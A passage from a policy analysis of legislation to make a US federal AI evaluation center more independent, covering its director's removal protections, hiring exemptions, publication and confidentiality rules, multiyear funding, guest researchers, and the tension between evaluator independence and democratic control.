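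| Guest researchers and loans | Exchanges with similar institutes in friendly countries | A hiring freeze |

The bill would not prevent any of the five shocks in the worked example, because it does not restrict firings, reclassification, hiring freezes, budget cuts or orders to withhold a finding. It would give the center some influence, because the director would take part in interagency discussions of AI policy at the White House and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This access might have given the center's tests more weight in the June 2026 decision on Anthropic's models.

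H.R. 9363 would also let the Secretary hire up to 15 scientific and professional staff outside the normal rules and pay them up to the Vice President's salary. In the worked example, 15 people would fill most of a federal core but only a small part of a 100-person civil service unit. Roll Call reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, offered an amendment to remove the limit but withdrew it because the right number was not yet clear. The exemption covers hiring and pay but does not mention removal, so it is unclear how secure these jobs would be.

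Under the bill, the Secretary would appoint CAISSI's director for no fixed term. Federal programs whose heads had fixed terms scored better in David Lewis's study, but a fixed term alone is weak protection. President Trump dismissed FBI Director James Comey in the fourth year of a ten-year term. Congress could require a good reason for removal, as it did for members of the MSPB, but an appeals court upheld one member's dismissal despite that requirement. Courts have traditionally accepted more protection for officials who report to a department head, so they might be more willing to uphold such a rule for CAISSI's director. At a contractor-run center, the company's board would choose the director, and the contract could require Commerce to explain any objection in writing.

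The publication rules are the weakest part of the bill. The director could release an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate", but a Secretary who can dismiss the director can also influence that decision. The bill would bar the center from publishing information a company had supplied unless the company consented. It isn't clear whether this covers test results the center produced itself using the company's model. If it does, companies could block unfavorable findings. A confidentiality rule is still necessary, since developers would otherwise be reluctant to share unreleased models.

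A stronger clause could require the center to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days, unless a named official gave Congress a written security reason for withholding it. Officials could still keep dangerous details secret, but one of them would have to take responsibility for doing so. Congress could require the same clause in a contractor's agreement. This would protect the independence of findings more than changing who employs the evaluators.

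To make funding steadier, the CAISI+ plan recommends a five-year authorization, a multiyear appropriation with its own budget line, and a GAO review in the third year. The draft Great American AI Act would raise funding only for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. IFP estimates that the center needs $84 million a year to do everything the AI Action Plan assigned to it, and $26 million for a minimal version. The administration requested $27 million for 2027. A multiyear appropriation would delay the 30% cut in the worked example, though a later Congress could take back any unspent money.

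Congress could also create a foundation to raise private money for NIST, as the proposed EPIC Act would. The foundation could pay for fellowships and research partnerships that are hard to fund from the federal budget. But its donors would include industry, and an evaluation body that accepted money from AI companies would become somewhat less dependent on politics but more dependent on those companies.

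Borrowing staff from universities is easier. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* (2025) listed guest researchers and collaborations with nonprofits alongside federal jobs. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows temporary assignments from outside the federal government, and one of CAISI's teams takes research associates through the National Academies. If 20 of the 100 people in the civil service unit were guests, and the center could keep replacing them, a two-year hiring freeze would leave 78 people instead of 72. Officials could undo this small improvement by not renewing the guests' agreements. IFP regards temporary assignments as a stopgap that could not sustain even a minimal center.

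The Senate has its own bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would also write the center into law. It would set security rules for temporary fellows from outside the government, extend NIST's power to hire technical experts through 2035, and require audits by GAO and the inspector general, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Like the Saving the Civil Service Act, these bills will lapse if they don't pass by January 2027.

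### Independence and democratic control

Safeguards that make an evaluation body harder to influence also make it harder for elected officials to correct. The administration used this argument to defend Schedule Policy/Career, and it has some force here. Evaluators make partly political judgments, such as whether to spend a limited budget testing for biological weapons risks, Chinese propaganda or the loss of human control over AI. They may have strong views or hope to work for the companies they test. If a director with a fixed term and guaranteed funding chose badly, voters would have little recourse for several years.

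The objection is strongest when the body's findings have legal force. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a failed evaluation could keep a product off the market, which is a good reason to have an accountable official make the final decision. H.R. 9363 expressly denies the center any power to regulate or enforce. A center that can only measure and advise poses a much smaller threat to democratic control, because elected officials can ignore it.

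Congress and the President could also openly decide which risks the center studies and how much money it gets, while leaving the evaluators to decide what the tests found. This division is imperfect because choosing a test or a passing score can determine the result. But suppressing a completed finding is hard to defend on democratic grounds, because voters can't judge how officials handled a risk if those officials hid the evidence of it.
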